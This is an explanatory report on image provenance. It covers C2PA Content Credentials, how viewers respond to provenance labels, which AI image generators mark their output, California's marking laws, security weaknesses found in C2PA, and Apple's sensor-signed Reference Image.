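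Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, began testing Content Credentials on its website's photographs in 2026. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two cameras that sign pictures, and a certificate identifies Suspilne as the publisher. If somebody calls one of those photographs a deepfake, Suspilne can point to a signed history from camera to website. A Ukrainian civilian who films an attack on an ordinary phone gains nothing from this, and may look less credible by comparison.

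Critics fear that comparison most. Once audiences expect credentials, a liar can say that genuine footage would have had one. This is still a prediction. In the cases above, the accusers relied on visual flaws, invented evidence or bare assertion, and none of these accounts describes anyone citing a missing credential. Accusers evidently don't need that argument. Saeed Ismail, a young man raising money for his family in Gaza, had to defend himself after people cited the garbled English embroidered on his blanket to claim he was an AI creation.

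Someone could dismiss a genuine picture as fake because it has no credential. This argument would be weak until nearly all genuine pictures had credentials, but it could persuade viewers before then, since few know how common credentials are. A broadcaster that displays the "cr" mark could reduce this risk by telling its audience that most genuine pictures do not have one.

### How viewers respond to labels

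*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 6,114 people from the audiences of six major news sources in the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway. Each participant judged six previews of news articles with images. Some images had a C2PA provenance label, in one of three levels of detail, and others had none. The labels made images seem more transparent and credible, and increased trust in the news source.

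This supports the case for displaying credentials and gives publishers a commercial reason to adopt them. It also means that an unlabelled image is at a disadvantage when people can compare it with a labelled one. The result does not show whether labels lower trust in unlabelled images or only raise it in labelled ones. To find out, researchers could show one group only unlabelled images and another group the same images mixed with labelled ones. If the second group trusted the unlabelled images less, that would directly support WITNESS's fear of a divide.

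More trust also doesn't mean better judgement. Trattner and colleagues measured how viewers felt about images and news sources, and a label can improve those feelings even when the content is misleading. The World Privacy Forum describes a media company that announced a video verification process using Content Credentials and later had to publish a correction because a social media user had misleadingly edited the "verified" video to include parts of an older, unrelated one.

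## The view that provenance cannot keep up with open generators

A platform can keep or display a marker only if somebody put one in the file. Sceptics think the scheme therefore fails where it matters most, because anyone planning to deceive people can pick an AI generator that adds no marker.

Proponents of this view argue that credentials depend on the toolmaker's cooperation, since C2PA (2025) designed its specifications for "global, opt-in, adoption" and a generator's output carries a credential only if the toolmaker adds one. Even a cooperative toolmaker has limited control over an open generator. Most marking happens in a separate step after the model has made the picture. A user who runs the model on their own computer can skip that step, and people who want to deceive have a reason to. Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, concede that malicious content from open-source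 models "will not carry these disclosures".

If the argument is right, AI labels appear mostly on content whose makers had the least reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose 1,000 AI images include 50 meant to deceive, and that 90% of the harmless images but only 20% of the deceptive ones carry a marker. A platform that read every marker would label 865 of the 1,000 images, or 87%, but only 10 of the 50 deceptive ones.

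The claim that deceivers will choose open generators is plausible, but there seems to be no good count of the tools they use. Someone who wants a quick hoax may well use whatever app is on their phone. The evidence is clearer for fake nude pictures of real people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) links the spread of apps that make them to open-source models, and cites 200 million visits to such sites in the first half of 2024. But labels would do little about this abuse, since the pictures harm their victims even when viewers know they are fake.

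### Which generators mark their output

The best count comes from *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025), also known as "Missing the Mark", which tested 50 widely used image generators. The researchers asked each generator for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata, watermarks and credentials, and read each provider's documentation.

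| Type of system | Tested | Marked at least some images |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service, such as ChatGPT or Gemini | 10 | 8 |
| Service that reaches another company's model online | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 10 | 2 |
| App that uses an outside model under its own brand | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) |

Five of the 19 marked only some of their images. Only five of the 50 systems used C2PA: ChatGPT, Adobe Firefly, Runway, Bing Image Creator and Mistral's Le Chat. Nine put a visible label on the picture, but five of those let users remove it, in some cases for a fee. The other four are probably the 8% that the abstract reports for visible labels.

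The survey gives a small phone app the same weight as ChatGPT, so the share of all AI images that carry a marker could be far higher than 38%. It also predates the European and Californian marking rules. But it supports the sceptics on open models. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two leading developers of open image models, use a public watermarking library, yet Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find the library's watermark in the output of many services built on the two companies' models. Those services had apparently just not carried the marking over, with no evident wish to deceive anyone.

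Membership of C2PA does not guarantee that a company will attach Content Credentials to its generators' output either. Indicator's March 2026 audit found that Meta did not seem to attach them to images and videos from meta.ai. Meta says that it uses an invisible watermark, but when Rijsbosch and colleagues wrote, the company had not released a detector that would let outsiders read the watermark.

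### What marking the popular tools can achieve

Defenders of marking can reply that most people never run a model at home. If the most used commercial tools mark their output, platforms can catch much casual deception, and a watermark can be used to find a manifest that the file has lost. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found that, among apps that name their underlying model, most use models from a few developers. If those developers built a watermark into the model itself, app makers who now simply neglect to add one would have to remove it deliberately.

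Built-in watermarks work fairly well against users who make little effort to remove them, but poorly against determined ones. Young and colleagues cite research that removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and they expect sophisticated actors to defeat every current method. Copies of older models without a built-in watermark will also remain in circulation.

Young and colleagues regard AI detectors as the main defence against deliberate misuse of open generators. Detectors look for traces of generation in the picture or sound and need no marker. The researchers speculate that proprietary detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. In the earlier example of 900 real and 100 fake images, a detector that correctly classified 95% of each kind would flag 95 fakes and 45 real images, so about a third of the flagged images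 would be real. In some studies, deliberate attacks cut the share of deepfakes that a detector caught to below 30%. Young and colleagues add that the fakes a very good detector misses may do the most damage, because people will trust its results.

### How far California's rule for model hosts can reach

From 1 January 2027, California will bar hosting platforms from knowingly offering generators that don't mark their output. A California Legislature analysis defines a hosting platform as any website or app from which a Californian can download a generator's source code or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), free or paid. Hugging Face appears to fit that definition.

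The rule applies earlier in the supply chain than the EU's. Rijsbosch and colleagues read the AI Act's marking duty as covering finished systems, such as a web tool, but not the models they are built on. Open-source systems are not exempt, so the burden may fall on small app makers and not on the large developers whose models they use.

In September 2026 California widened its law further with the bill SB 1000. Previously, only makers of generators with more than a million monthly users had to put a hidden marker in AI-made media. The requirement now covers anyone who makes a generator that is publicly accessible in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A small team that publishes an open model could therefore have to build in marking.

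But the law has much less force once somebody has downloaded a copy. Under the enacted text, as published by CalMatters (2026), a developer who knows that an identifiable licensee has altered a generator so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. A licensee who gets a notice has 96 hours to fix the generator or stop using it. However, the developer has no duty to monitor licensees and will rarely know who is running an open model on a home computer. A ban on future hosting also doesn't recall the copies people already have.

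Hosts also have some leeway, because the ban covers only what they "knowingly" offer, and hosts outside the United States may ignore it. The law requires a marker that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as is technically feasible. The developer of an open model could argue that no such marker is feasible in software that users can rewrite. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* lists developers, large platforms and camera makers as liable for a new violation each day, but does not list hosts.

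The rule will probably make marking the default on the best-known sites, which should affect people who use the first model they find. This strengthens the case for marking popular tools, but someone who looks for an unmarked generator will still find one.

### Vouching for real recordings

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the state's plan as labelling all AI-made content "fake", labelling a significant portion of real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently. Labelling real content does not require forgers to cooperate, because an open generator, however good, cannot produce a camera's signature without access to the camera's key. Young and colleagues expect AI-made media to eventually outnumber authentic media, and argue that the priority must be "certifying reality itself".

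This second reply works only if cameras sign nothing but their own photographs, and if checking tools detect when a camera has signed something else. The case of Nikon's Z6 III casts doubt on both conditions. Golaszewski and colleagues recount that Adam Horshack used the camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, and every checking tool should then have stopped trusting it. More than six months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither tool showed users that the certificate had been revoked.

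Golaszewski and colleagues trace this to the C2PA standard, which makes checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns. The standard permits only one method, which is to ask an online service about the certificate. The researchers argue that a downloadable list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but C2PA forbids such lists.

Their wider study includes the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, which used mathematical models to search for ways the protocols could fail. They judged C2PA against two security goals that it claims: detecting tampering with a credential and detecting changes to the protected parts of a file. They added three goals they consider essential: the camera and the checker should agree on the time of signing, conforming checkers should agree with one another, and a change anywhere in the file should be detectable. They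 concluded that C2PA met none of the five. They found, among other faults, that someone could replace a trusted timestamp without detection, and that the conformance program certified products largely on the makers' own reports, without examining how the products worked.

The conclusion is severe partly because the researchers set three of the goals themselves. For example, C2PA deliberately leaves some bytes unprotected so that people can remove a location later. The revocation problem is harder to excuse because a stolen or misused key undermines every goal, including the two that C2PA claims. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

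C2PA appears not to have published a direct reply, but it adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of its specifications, in January 2026. Google also adopted some in its Pixel 10 Pro. The researchers say that version 2.4 of the specifications, in April, addressed none of their concerns.

Young and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about signing on devices. They think high-confidence results are not feasible when a conventional offline camera or recorder adds the credential, because such devices poorly protect the signing software and key from whoever holds them. The problem is worst on personal computers, whose owners can alter almost any program. Modern phones are much better because they can isolate the signing software and report whether someone has modified it. Young and colleagues propose using a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware that the rest of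 the device cannot tamper with. Version 2.3 also lets a certificate reflect how secure the device is, although nobody has settled how to show that to viewers.

### Apple's Reference Image

In September 2026 Apple announced a camera mode that moves the signature into the image sensor. Apple (2026) calls it Reference Image and offers it on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. It works as follows:

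1. The photographer turns the mode on, and the sensor restarts in a state that prevents its own software from changing the pixels. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each sensor created its own key in the factory and never releases the private half.
2. The sensor signs the raw pixels immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system receives them. The phone's security chip signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom.
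3. The phone attaches two time bounds. It regularly collects a signed time token from Apple, on average every 15 minutes, and the latest token proves that the capture came later. After the capture it requests a second token, which proves that the capture came earlier. If the tokens read 14:00 and 14:10, the photographer took the picture between those times.
4. The signed bundle stays on the phone as a "digital negative". If the photographer chooses to develop it, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple says it built so that nobody, including Apple, can see the data. The servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable picture with as little processing as possible, and sign the result.

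The photographer gets a normal photo, which they can edit freely, and a Reference Image to compare it with. Every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature, so a viewer cannot tell which phone took it or whether two pictures came from the same phone.

Ordinary timestamps don't provide the earlier of these bounds, the time after which an image must have been taken. With it, a photographer could rebut a claim of advance recording like the one TASS made about Zelensky's Kupiansk video, although Reference Image makes only photographs. The gap between the bounds also depends on the phone's connection, and could grow to days during an internet blackout.

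Apple presents the Reference Image as a correction of C2PA. It objects that C2PA systems attach provenance after capture and then certify a chain of edits, so a failure anywhere in the chain can mislead viewers who have no way to detect it. It also says that these systems can endanger photographers by tying a picture to a device or a person. The first objection has some force, since a checker has to trust each editing program's record of the previous step. But newspapers crop and adjust nearly every picture they publish, and C2PA records those changes. A Reference Image shows only what the original looked like, so viewers have to compare it with the published picture themselves.

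Gregory has worked on trusted-camera tools at WITNESS for about fifteen years and helped write C2PA's guiding principles. He calls Apple's capture method the most reliable yet, and praises it for separating trust in a picture from the photographer's identity and for planning for failure. Apple scores the raw data for signs of fraud and can revoke every image from a suspect sensor. This is more precise than revoking a certificate that many cameras may share, but it will help only if the software that displays the images checks for revocation. C2PA's checkers failed to do this with Nikon.

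Gregory also notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the fraud check looks for photographs of a screen, a common way to get a real camera to sign a photo of a fake scene. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) raised the same problem and pointed out that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

A second system could also make provenance harder to display. Young and colleagues think provenance is unlikely to succeed broadly without standards that work together. SB 1000's author told the Assembly committee that platforms might never read or display markers that do not fit current standards. California's requirements for platforms cover only formats that comply with or work with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, and it is unclear whether Apple's format qualifies. Apple has promised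 that other companies' viewers will be able to show Reference Images. Until they can, most people may be unable to see a photographer's proof, even if it is excellent.

### California's duty on camera makers

California will push makers of phones, cameras and voice recorders towards signing. Any such device first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 must offer a hidden marker and add it by default, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Earlier models are exempt, so coverage will rise only as people replace their devices.

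Young and colleagues worry about the quality of those markers. The law accepts data that follow any widely adopted specification from a standards body, which could include ordinary photo metadata that anyone can edit. Platforms might then display a false date or device name while apparently complying with the law. Reference Image is hard to forge, but users have to switch it on. Apple will therefore probably need another marker that is on by default for phones it first produces from 2028, and the law does not require that marker to be a Content Credential.
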